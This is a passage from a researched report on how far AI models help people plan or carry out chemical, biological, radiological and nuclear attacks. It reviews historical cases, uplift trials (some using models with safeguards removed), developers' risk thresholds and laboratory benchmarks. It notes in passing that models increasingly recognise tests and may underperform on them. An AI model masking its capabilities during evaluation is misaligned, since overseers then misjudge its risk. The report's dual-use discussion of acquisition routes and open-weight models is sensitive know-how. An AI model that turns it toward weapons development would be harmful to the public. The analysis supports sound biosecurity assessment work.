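Policing had a similar effect, even though it was lax. In 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the cult dismantled its weapons facilities, which police did not know existed, because it thought a raid was coming. Police later had evidence that the cult was making chemical weapons, but no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. Danzig and his co-authors concluded that even occasional police pressure can badly disrupt a programme.

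They also warned against taking comfort from Aum's failures. The group kept trying after accidents and botched attacks, and some of its successes directly followed failures. An observer in 1993 would have seen a rich but incompetent group and might well have stopped worrying.

### The anthrax letters

Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state actors to make and spread an airborne biological weapon. One was Aum's, which failed. In the other, in September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. As far as anyone knows, the attacker had neither Aum's wealth nor its numbers.

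The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for years. He died by suicide in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. The Department of Justice closed the case in 2010, naming Ivins as the sole culprit.

If the FBI was right, neither materials nor practical skill was much of an obstacle for Ivins. His legitimate job gave him a dangerous strain, a suitable laboratory and decades of training, so checks on buyers would not have stopped him.

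The FBI's scientific case rested largely on genetics. Investigators compared the spores in the letters with samples from many laboratories and traced them to a flask in Ivins's care, then used ordinary detective work to rule out other people with access to it. At the FBI's request, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the science. It reported in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it, and that science alone could not settle where the spores came from. The committee was not asked to judge whether Ivins was guilty and did not do so.

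These doubts weaken the case against Ivins more than the lesson about access. The committee accepted the identification of the strain, which only a limited number of laboratories held, so the sender very probably worked in one of them or got the material from one. The committee also found no scientific basis for estimating what skills the sender had needed, so it is risky to cite the letters as proof either that the work is easy or that only a top specialist could do it.

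### How far the cases carry over to people with AI help

None of these people had a modern AI system, so it is fair to ask what one would have changed.

AI would probably not change the outcome for nuclear weapons. It could shorten the years of reading that the Livermore team needed, and might let less able physicists do the work. That matters more for a terrorist group than for a state, which can hire good physicists anyway. But even with a perfect design, a group can't build a bomb without fissile material. Bajema and Zarka wrote in September 2025 that acquiring and processing the material was still the fundamental challenge, and that AI did not much reduce the cost or risk of a nuclear programme. The experts they surveyed called AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser". The National Security Archive's historians made the same judgement about fissile material earlier that year.

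AI models have become far more capable since then, but in November 2026 the IAEA's most urgent complaint about Iran was still about uranium it had not verified and sites it had not inspected.

Libya is a less reassuring precedent because it lacked engineering capacity, and some of that is knowledge AI could teach. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to help less experienced states with reverse engineering, production and finding weak points in supply chains. An AI system might have helped Libya's engineers understand what they had bought. They would still have needed factories and years of practice, and outsiders could still have noticed any programme large enough to matter. AI might therefore have made Libya more like Iran, which took almost twenty years, rather than giving it a bomb quickly.

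AI advice could have made more difference to Aum. The cult's leaders kept the sensitive work among themselves to keep it secret, which cut them off from people with the right skills. With an AI system, they could have had expert advice without recruiting anyone who might talk. A company that runs such a system may notice and refuse to help, but it has no such chance with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run themselves. Advice would have been most useful in the biological programme, where the cult seems not to have understood its own failures. How far advice can replace hands-on laboratory practice is disputed.

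Aum might have ignored an AI's advice. Its leaders exaggerated their progress to please their guru, and people who ignore bad news from colleagues may ignore it from a machine. Advice also could not have supplied a harmful strain. But the cult's chemists obtained what they needed without AI, so the difficulty of getting materials did not stop the chemical programme.

The anthrax letters are the case that applies most directly to AI, because the sender already had access to the materials. Even an expert insider might learn something from a chatbot, since expertise is narrow and someone who can grow an organism may know little about the other steps. In biology, Bajema and Zarka count people of middling ability, such as scientists who lack knowledge of weaponisation, among those who would gain most from AI. But they also judge that AI helps mainly with early research and design and much less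 with weaponisation, partly because little relevant data exists. A scientist like this who already had a dangerous strain would face no material barrier, but might still get little help from AI with weaponisation.

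## Do AI-generated plans add much to what books and the internet offer?

The Livermore physicists designed a bomb from published sources in the 1960s, and Aum's chemists planned their work without AI, so able people evidently could make serious plans before chatbots existed. AI's effect depends on how much better people plan with a chatbot than with a search engine and textbooks. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure this difference in planning uplift studies.

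### How a planning study works

The researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, usually novices with a little scientific training. They randomly assign the participants to two groups, so that the groups are likely to start out roughly equal in ability. Everyone gets the same fictional task and the same amount of time. One group can use only the internet, while the other can also use an AI model. Experts then score the plans, ideally without knowing who had AI, and the researchers compare the groups' average scores.

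Everything stops at the written plan, so nobody finds out whether a seller would have agreed.

How much a new AI model adds depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices using the model score 60 out of 100. If novices with no help score 10, the model has multiplied their score by six. If those with a search engine score 40, it has multiplied it by 1.5. And if those with an open-weight model that is already available score 57, the new model has added almost nothing. The comparison with a search engine shows what AI has changed overall, but judging the effect of one more release requires a comparison with existing open-weight models.

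Comparing AI users with people who only use a search engine is also becoming less realistic, because many people who search the internet are now using AI as well. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had to tell the group without AI to use Google's plain web results, because the ordinary results page can open with an AI summary.

### The trials of 2024 and 2025

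The early results were reassuring. For RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams spend up to seven weeks planning a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with an AI model too. Both sets of plans scored poorly. They also found that the models mostly repeated what was already online. Gupta and colleagues, reviewing this work, count 15 teams and give a p-value of 0.64 for the difference in scores between the two groups. This means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time.

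The study had so few teams that it could have detected only a very large effect. It also used models from the summer of 2023, so it is weak evidence of what people can do with AI today.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* in the same month. Its researchers recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and let half of each group use the GPT-4 model as well as the internet. The tasks covered five stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored acquisition separately from the others. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

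This result shows only that the researchers couldn't tell a small improvement from luck, though people often cite it as proof that AI made no difference. The experts seemed to gain more than the students, the opposite of what one would expect if chatbots mainly help beginners. But the experts had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse sensitive questions, which may explain part of the gap.

A year later the results looked different. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a "bioweapons acquisition uplift trial" in its May 2025 system card (a document about a model's abilities and safety) for Claude Opus 4. "Acquisition" here seems to mean obtaining a weapon, so it covers more than getting materials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan. The control group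 had basic internet resources, and other participants could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times the control group's score. The groups were tiny, and Anthropic gave a margin of about 13 percentage points either way for both the control and Opus 4 groups, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

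A score 2.53 times as high also doesn't mean an attack is 2.53 times as likely to succeed, because a rubric gives points for each part a planner gets right, while one serious mistake can ruin the whole attempt. Anthropic also asked experts to probe the models. According to The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*, the experts noted "substantially increased risk" in parts of the pathway with Claude Opus 4, but both new models made critical errors that would have stopped many people in practice.

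### Novices who outscored experts

Zhang and colleagues ran a broader test in biology. Participants worked at a computer on difficult questions and design problems relevant to biosecurity, not on attack plans, and spent up to 13 hours on the longest task. Those with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025 and check one against another.

Novices with AI answered a little over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. That makes them closer to 3.5 times as accurate, rather than the 4.16 times given in the headline result. The 4.16 appears to be a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and Zhang and colleagues label its range of uncertainty (2.63 to 6.87) that way. The improvement is still large, although most answers were wrong in both groups.

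On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts with the internet but no AI scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41.3% and experts scored 31.0%. The comparison favors the novices because they had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. The novices' results on the written and multiple-choice tests came from only ten people, none with a science background. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks.

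The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On one molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49.2% and novices using AI scored 25.3%. People evidently ignored good advice or asked the wrong questions. Participants using AI were also overconfident, and were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident. This matters for someone carrying out a plan in the real world, because they could miss its errors.

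AI did not help on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology problem on which novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. All the participants had received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues think this removed AI's advantage, because participants no longer had to find the right source. If they are right, part of what AI gives a novice is the right document, and a novice who already has it gains less. This result is less reliable than the others, though, because part of the instructions was accidentally missing and some models refused to help.

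Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, set a much stricter test in the study that confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons. They collected plans from 527 people for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, with an ordinary search engine as the baseline. They looked separately at plans written from scratch with AI and plans written without AI and then revised with it. They counted uplift as material only if some measure of quality improved significantly, and by at least a tenth of its scale, in both cases.

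In chemistry, experts judged the AI's instruction to be at expert level in 69% of the assisted plans, yet those plans were not materially better than plans made with a search engine. Testing only what a model can say can therefore be misleading, because even expert-level teaching can add little to a particular task if the same material is easy to find elsewhere.

The lack of material uplift in biology may be consistent with the large gains that Zhang and colleagues measured, because answering a hard question is only one part of writing a plan that works from beginning to end, and the two teams tested different models. The uplift in radiological plans was concerning because radioactive sources often go missing. Amazon changed its model before release and found that the radiological plans then fell below the threshold.

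### When the baseline is another AI model

Developers increasingly compare a new model with those already available. Before releasing its open-weight model Beam, for example, Reflection AI compared it with 12 others (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). On a test about human pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48% and 61%, against a reference score of 31% for human experts. Beam came first by only 0.3 percentage points, and it ranked in the middle or lower on most of the other biology tests.

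Reflection AI also ran a trial in which twenty people without science degrees had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but a single Kimi K3 user who scored 56 accounts for nearly all of the difference. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero.

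Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no group working without AI. It does show that most beginners made no real progress in an afternoon with either model, though one person in 20 did much better, which the averages don't show. The company notes that the trial did not test laboratory skill or access to materials and equipment.

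Reflection AI's overall argument is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already there. If an attacker can download an equally capable model, Beam gives them little that is new. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but it becomes a problem when every developer uses it, because each new model then becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each gave 10% more help than the one before, each increase would look small, but together they would multiply the help by 2.6.

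One chatbot's refusals give limited protection if people can switch to a model that refuses less often. Ten of the 13 models that Reflection AI tested refused no more than 36% of requests that an outside test classed as high-risk, while Beam refused about 65%. If a model is open-weight, its files stay in circulation even after the company withdraws it.

### What developers now conclude

Most large AI companies set capability thresholds and promise extra safeguards when a model reaches them. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, describe the threshold Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4. It covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic and other companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer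 rule out that their models could give this kind of help.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. A model has "CB-2" capabilities if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

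During 2026, it became normal for Anthropic to treat its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities. It said in July that it was doing so for Claude Opus 5, and in September for Claude Opus 5.5. Also in September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 does have these capabilities, which is a slightly stronger finding. In 16 months, the company had gone from being unable to rule out that its models could seriously help novices to expecting that they could.

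The argument has shifted to CB-2. Anthropic has so far judged that its models fall short of it, but with less and less confidence. It said this judgement was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the Mythos 5.2 system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the verdict but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

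The most informative tests need people, and expert trials are slow and expensive, while new models now appear every month or two. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for relying on evaluations that take a lot of human work, and dates the company's newest automated test for CB-2 to May 2026. Bengio and colleagues also say that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a poor result may understate what a model can do.

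These companies are also judging their own products, and they have an obvious commercial reason to find low risk. Anthropic's CB-1 findings are more credible because they run against that interest by bringing restrictions. The company sells the same underlying model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for biomedical work must apply through a verification programme.

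We can learn little about materials from this. Anthropic's short definition of CB-1 concerns synthesising a weapon and does not mention obtaining the ingredients. A model could pass the threshold by explaining laboratory work extremely well to someone who cannot get the ingredients.

### Collecting facts, correcting mistakes and inventing things

The studies disagree less once we separate the different things that an AI model can do for a planner.

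AI adds least when it collects known facts. Books and websites already contain them, so a chatbot mainly saves time. We would expect RAND's null result if the models of 2023 did little more than collect such facts. Saving time matters because so many people give up early, but a patient person could have found the same facts without AI.

A chatbot can also point out the mistake in a particular plan, much as it could tell a baker why a loaf came out flat, and the evidence suggests that this helps more than supplying information. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, answers that people wrote with AI were 37 percentage points more likely to correct major errors, while the frequency of independent research and explanation hardly changed. The researchers suggest that error correction may account for more of the improvement than information gathering does.

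That finding is tentative, because an AI model did the labelling and the range of uncertainty runs from about 6 points to 67. The participants also saw it differently. When they named the most useful kind of help, 35% chose explanations of concepts and only 12% chose spotting errors. But people don't always know what helped them, and the finding fits the ordinary experience of learning from a tutor.

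AI can also produce designs that nobody has written down. The best-known demonstration is *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins. Two of them worked at a small American drug company whose software proposes new medicines and normally penalizes molecules it predicts to be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, they changed the software to reward predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it listed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons and many new molecules.

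The AI produced a list of 40,000 molecules, which journalists sometimes describe as inventing 40,000 chemical weapons. The researchers made none of the molecules and did not check whether anyone could. To make one, a chemist would need a workable method, the precursors, the equipment and a safe place to work. The product would also have to survive storage and be as poisonous as the software predicted. Many of the molecules would presumably fail to meet at least one of these requirements, though nobody knows how many.

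Most attackers may not want a new molecule. Aum used an agent that chemists had known for decades. A novel design could matter more to a state or a well-funded group that already has good chemists, partly because laws that list specific substances may not cover it. Such groups could make the most use of AI's original designs, but they also need the least help with the rest of the work.

### Two explosions in 2025

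Real attackers have begun to use chatbots, and their cases provide a rough check on the trials. On 1 January 2025 a serving US Army special forces soldier died when he blew up a rented truck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, and seven other people had minor injuries. Kevin McMahill, the Las Vegas sheriff, said the soldier had used ChatGPT in his preparations, the first such case he knew of in the United States. Police said the soldier had asked it about explosives and the law on buying some of the goods.

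OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given the user information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activity. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. The goods were legal to buy, and he had years of military training.

In May 2025 a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. According to the FBI, records from an AI chat program showed he had looked up information about explosives. Prosecutors charged a second man with supplying him with chemicals. The FBI said the second man also had an explosives recipe resembling one from a bombing thirty years earlier. He died in custody before trial.

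Investigators established that the Las Vegas and Palm Springs attackers both consulted a chatbot, but not that either needed to, and nobody can rerun their preparations with only a search engine to find out. The Las Vegas attacker's questions sound like ones a search would have answered, and the alleged source of the chemicals in Palm Springs was an accomplice. Neither case gives any sign that AI supplied something the attacker could not have found elsewhere. It may have saved them time or given them confidence, which would leave little trace in the evidence.

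The two cases show that difficulty getting materials did not stop either man. A determined person could get both the information and the materials for explosives, so AI could add little.

### Were plans ever scarce?

Some people conclude from this evidence that plans were never scarce, and the published record has grown enormously since the Livermore experiment. They see a chatbot as a faster way to find published information, and think the work that comes after reading is still what stops people. The 2024 trials and the two explosions support this view, as does the virology task on which AI stopped helping once everyone had the right paper.

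Others think this confuses information with help. A library full of scattered documents, some of them wrong, is of little use to someone who can't tell which are relevant. An adviser who knows the field can also answer follow-up questions and notice mistakes, and until recently only another person could do that.

In biology trials with 2023 models, people with enough time did roughly as well without a chatbot as with one. Trials with 2025 models mostly suggest that chatbots do more than speed up access to existing information, and the case for this is probably stronger with today's models than those results suggest. For explosives, whose basics have been in print for generations, chatbots still seem to offer only faster access, although none of these trials tested this.

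The two views also concern different people. A trained chemist with a good library may lose very little by working without AI. But the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study who had only the internet got only about one answer in 20 right, even though they had access to the published literature and hours to read it.

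## Do people with AI help get further in a real laboratory?

To learn whether better advice leads to better work, researchers have to put people in a laboratory and check what they produce. This is slow and expensive, and most such trials had ten participants or fewer.

The large exception is a trial that Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. The results appeared the following February, from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

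### Eight weeks at the bench

Active Site recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' practical experience of the kinds of work involved. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using chatbots.

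The trial had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, about a month of full-time work. Staff taught only safety. Participants worked alone and received only a general statement of what each task should achieve.

The five tasks were micropipetting (measuring out tiny volumes), cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling DNA), virus production and RNA quantification (measuring genetic material). Together they imitate the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose harmless materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so nobody came close to making anything dangerous. The main question was how many people would complete all of cell culture, cloning and virus production, which the researchers called the core sequence.

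Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The p-value, the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference, was 0.759. The groups differed by only one finisher, so this is not evidence that AI made people do worse.

In cell culture, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The p-value was 0.059, just above the 0.05 threshold conventionally used for statistical significance. The test checked only for an improvement, and checking for a difference in either direction would have given a weaker result. With four tasks to compare, there was also about a one-in-five chance that at least one would produce a p-value this low by luck.

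Still, other results suggest the help was real. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The AI group as a whole also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

### Too few finishers to compare

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. It depends on both how many people take part and how many succeed, and Active Site had planned for far more successes than it got.

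| Share completing the core sequence | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the planning assumptions had been right, about 14 people without AI and 31 with it would have finished, and the difference would have been obvious. Only nine people finished in total, so the trial could have missed even a large benefit. Even if ten people with AI had finished and only five without, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

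The result is therefore compatible with AI making people anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely to finish. This is the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data. The top of that range would raise completion from 6.6% to about 17%. That increase is slightly larger than the 10 percentage points that Righetti, who is also one of this trial's senior authors, assumed in the main scenario for AI-assisted epidemics. The trial neither supports that assumption nor rules it out.

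The researchers pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). So if 20 in 100 novices could complete a task with the internet alone, the best guess is that 28 could do it with AI, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52.

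Under the statistical model, there is about an 85% chance that AI helps at all. That is decent evidence of a modest benefit, though Hong and colleagues chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished. They argue that it probably rules out a gain of more than 2.6 times. That limit applies to AI models from mid-2025 used by people with four hours' training, and they warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate.

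### Getting further without finishing

Counting only the people who finish a task treats someone who failed at the last step the same as someone who never began. The researchers therefore divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of cloning.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so an early lead tends to show up again in every later count. An analysis that accounts for this ordering puts the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

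The AI group may have been on its way to finishing when time ran out, in which case a longer trial would have found a larger effect. Or AI may bring people sooner to the hard part, where they get stuck like everyone else. The trial isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but one detail favours the second. People with AI first requested materials earlier than people without it, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

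Even if AI only helps people work faster, that could matter outside a trial. Righetti assumes that most people who attempt something like this give up within a few months. If that's right, getting past the discouraging early stage sooner would mean more of them keep trying.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. That makes sense for work that depends on seeing how a hand moves or what healthy cells look like. YouTube is part of the baseline, since anyone could watch it long before chatbots existed.

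People who used the chatbots more did no better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in tasks done on a computer, where models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

### A stocked laboratory

Active Site gave the participants a fully equipped laboratory, living cells and ready-made DNA, so they did not have to find or equip a laboratory or buy anything. An outside company analysed some of their samples and returned the results within a day. Hong and colleagues say that the study excluded acquiring materials and setting up the facility, and that the results do not show whether participants could have established a working laboratory of their own.

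The trial therefore tests skill, not access to materials. When the probabilities of success at planning, acquisition, production and use are multiplied together, the trial measures part of production and sets acquisition at 100%. The low completion rates are evidence that laboratory work is hard for beginners. People sometimes also cite them as evidence that physical barriers work, but materials would be just as hard to get if every participant had succeeded.

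Other features of the trial made success easier or harder than it would be in real life. Active Site paid participants by the hour and added a bonus at the end, which helps explain why they attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. A person working alone and in secret has no such support. The tasks were separate exercises, some of them simplified, and nobody had to combine them into one project. On the other hand, participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks, while someone with a strong motive could continue for a year.

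### Wrong advice

When novices with AI fail in the laboratory, the cause may be their poor manual skill or the AI. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tried to separate the two by comparing participants' conversations with the chatbots to their laboratory notebooks. SecureBio and RAND published the study, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, in November 2026.

They focused on molecular cloning. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right items from a supplied list and decide on a method, which takes no manual skill and is something a chatbot should be good at. By the original count, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them chose correctly. Only 12 went on to succeed, so practical skill looked like the obstacle.

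But the notebooks show that many of the 56 had requested several items at once, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 people used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and that another four had the right materials but used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded. The 12 who did were 41% of that group, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

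The 41% is an upper estimate of how often novices succeed at the practical part, because people who chose workable materials were probably more careful or more able than the rest. The others might have failed at the bench even with the right materials. The practical work was still difficult, since 17 of the 29 people who made workable choices failed. But about half of the people who requested materials had no chance of succeeding with what they chose, however skilled they were in the laboratory.

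The chatbots often caused the participants' problems. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice and responded badly to poorly worded questions. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and handle poorly worded questions better, so Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find greater uplift.

That seems likely, but it is a prediction. Beginners may not follow better answers, and in the trial, people without AI requested the right materials about as often as people with it. Correcting the advice would remove one cause of failure but leave the later ones in place. Finding out how much that would help would require another trial with real people.

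The reanalysis is also relevant to materials, though it wasn't designed to be. Even with everything in the stockroom, participants had to know what to take. Outside a trial, a person who orders the wrong item has to pay for it and order again. Advice that helps people choose correctly would weaken that part of the material barrier, even if each item remained as hard to buy as before.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

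Researchers were debating the role of practical skill in weapons work long before chatbots. Some see tacit knowledge as a lasting barrier, including Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who stressed intangible obstacles in explaining Aum Shinrikyo's failure, and Kathleen Vogel, who sat on the Active Site trial's advisory board. In their view, written instructions leave out much of what makes an experiment work. Experienced people hold that knowledge, often as a team in a particular laboratory, and it is hard to transfer. If so, a chatbot trained mostly on text would lack it too.

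Brent and McKelvey reject this in their 2025 RAND paper. They argue that safety assessments wrongly assume weapons work requires skills nobody can put into words. They say motivated people with little training have completed difficult technical projects from written guidance. Jia and colleagues at SecureBio dispute only how hard the basic skills are to learn. They say manual techniques take days to learn with a supervisor, and point to the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an international competition in engineering biology each year. They add that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

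The Active Site trial provides evidence for both sides. More than half of the people without AI succeeded at cell culture with no teacher, though people traditionally learn it by working beside someone experienced. Hong and colleagues say this was much better than they had expected, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that such skills pass only from person to person. But only nine of 153 people completed the core sequence, even though every material they needed was a few steps away.

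The reanalysis attributes some of those failures to bad advice rather than lack of skill, which helps SecureBio's case. But it comes from the same organisation, and Mak is an author of both pieces, so they should not count as independent support. SecureBio's explanation is still the more specific of the two explanations, because it is based on what participants wrote in their notebooks.

The two sides disagree mainly about which skills an attacker would need. Jia and colleagues say that the simplest path to causing harm with biology requires only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, an attacker's lack of experience protects the public for weeks or months, but if the work usually involves failures that no manual covers, the protection lasts for years. The public evidence can't settle this, partly because a proper test would require doing the dangerous work itself.

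Because its participants worked alone, the trial also could not show whether a team would share skills, as writers on anti-terrorism fear, or whether secrecy and bad management would ruin the team's work, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects.

On this evidence, basic manual skill looks like a weaker barrier than many people assume, while expert judgement still looks like a real one.

### AI on everyday laboratory work

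The newest models can also be tested on expert judgement, without novices taking part. They score far higher than specialists on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest model about 61% on a test where the expert baseline is 21.6%. But *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, points out that most biology benchmarks ask narrow factual questions, while real research is often ambiguous. Several benchmarks from the second half of 2026 are designed to be closer to everyday laboratory work.

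Much of a day in the laboratory is spent looking at things, and a biologist might show a chatbot a microscope image or a photograph of a plate of bacteria. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) collected 161 questions about such images from working biotechnology rather than from textbooks. It found that leading models could not interpret the images accurately, although scientists in the relevant field find them straightforward.

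Models are improving quickly at everyday laboratory tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points, compared with 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Its remaining mistakes were rather basic. In one task, it correctly identified two different patterns in an image but matched them to the wrong samples. In another, it missed some bacterial colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, so its result was about 12% too high. OpenAI cautioned that a higher score does not make the model's judgement reliable in a laboratory.

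Deciding what to do next seems to be harder for AI agents than reading a result. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, gave AI agents the information available at the time, and compared their choices with what the laboratory had done. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. Across all five agents, the pass rate was 47% for identifying what something was and 21% for choosing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

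The benchmark is small, each agent had one try at each task, and the company behind it sells data for training such agents. The laboratory's choice was also not always the only sensible one. In a follow-up test, Reilly and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra five decisions that every agent had got wrong, adding one sentence that directed its attention to evidence it already had. It then got all five right.

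The model had the knowledge but didn't apply it without a hint. An experienced scientist can give that hint and a beginner usually can't, which would help explain why models with high test scores helped so little in Active Site's laboratory. It also suggests that AI may currently be more useful to people who already have some training. That gap could close quickly, though, if developers train models to use the relevant knowledge without a hint, since the models wouldn't have to learn any new biology.

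Developers have also started to test whole projects. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of an evaluation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, including recovering from its own mistakes. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying. Like the Active Site trial, the simulation assumed a well-resourced facility, so the model never had to obtain one.

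## Can AI weaken the physical limit by ordering, outsourcing or automating?

Participants in Active Site's trial worked in a laboratory that someone else had equipped. Outside a trial, people have to equip their own, and those who think materials are the real limit usually assume that AI doesn't help them do so.

Much of the work of getting materials and equipment is office work. A buyer has to find out who sells a product or service, write to them, answer their questions and learn to use what they bought. A chatbot can help with all of this. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions in other software, might do some of it unaided. AI could also help someone hire a laboratory instead of building one.

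How much AI can help someone get materials or equipment depends on why they are hard to get. AI may solve the problem if the buyer doesn't know where to look, but better emails won't help a buyer who needs a license and can't get one. Chan and colleagues mention an early classroom exercise at MIT in which chatbots named candidate pandemic pathogens and suggested how to acquire them, all within an hour. The exercise tested only what the chatbots wrote, not whether anyone could obtain the pathogens by following their suggestions.

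The argument that AI can weaken the physical limit is strongest in biology, where companies already sell laboratory work to customers who never visit. Nuclear weapons are the weakest case, because few companies enrich uranium and governments watch them closely.

### From order to result

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers. *Cloud labs and remote research aren’t the future of science — they’re here* (Ireland, 2022) described two early providers, Emerald Cloud Lab and Strateos. In theory, anyone with a laptop and a credit card could "pay and play" with their instruments and chemicals.

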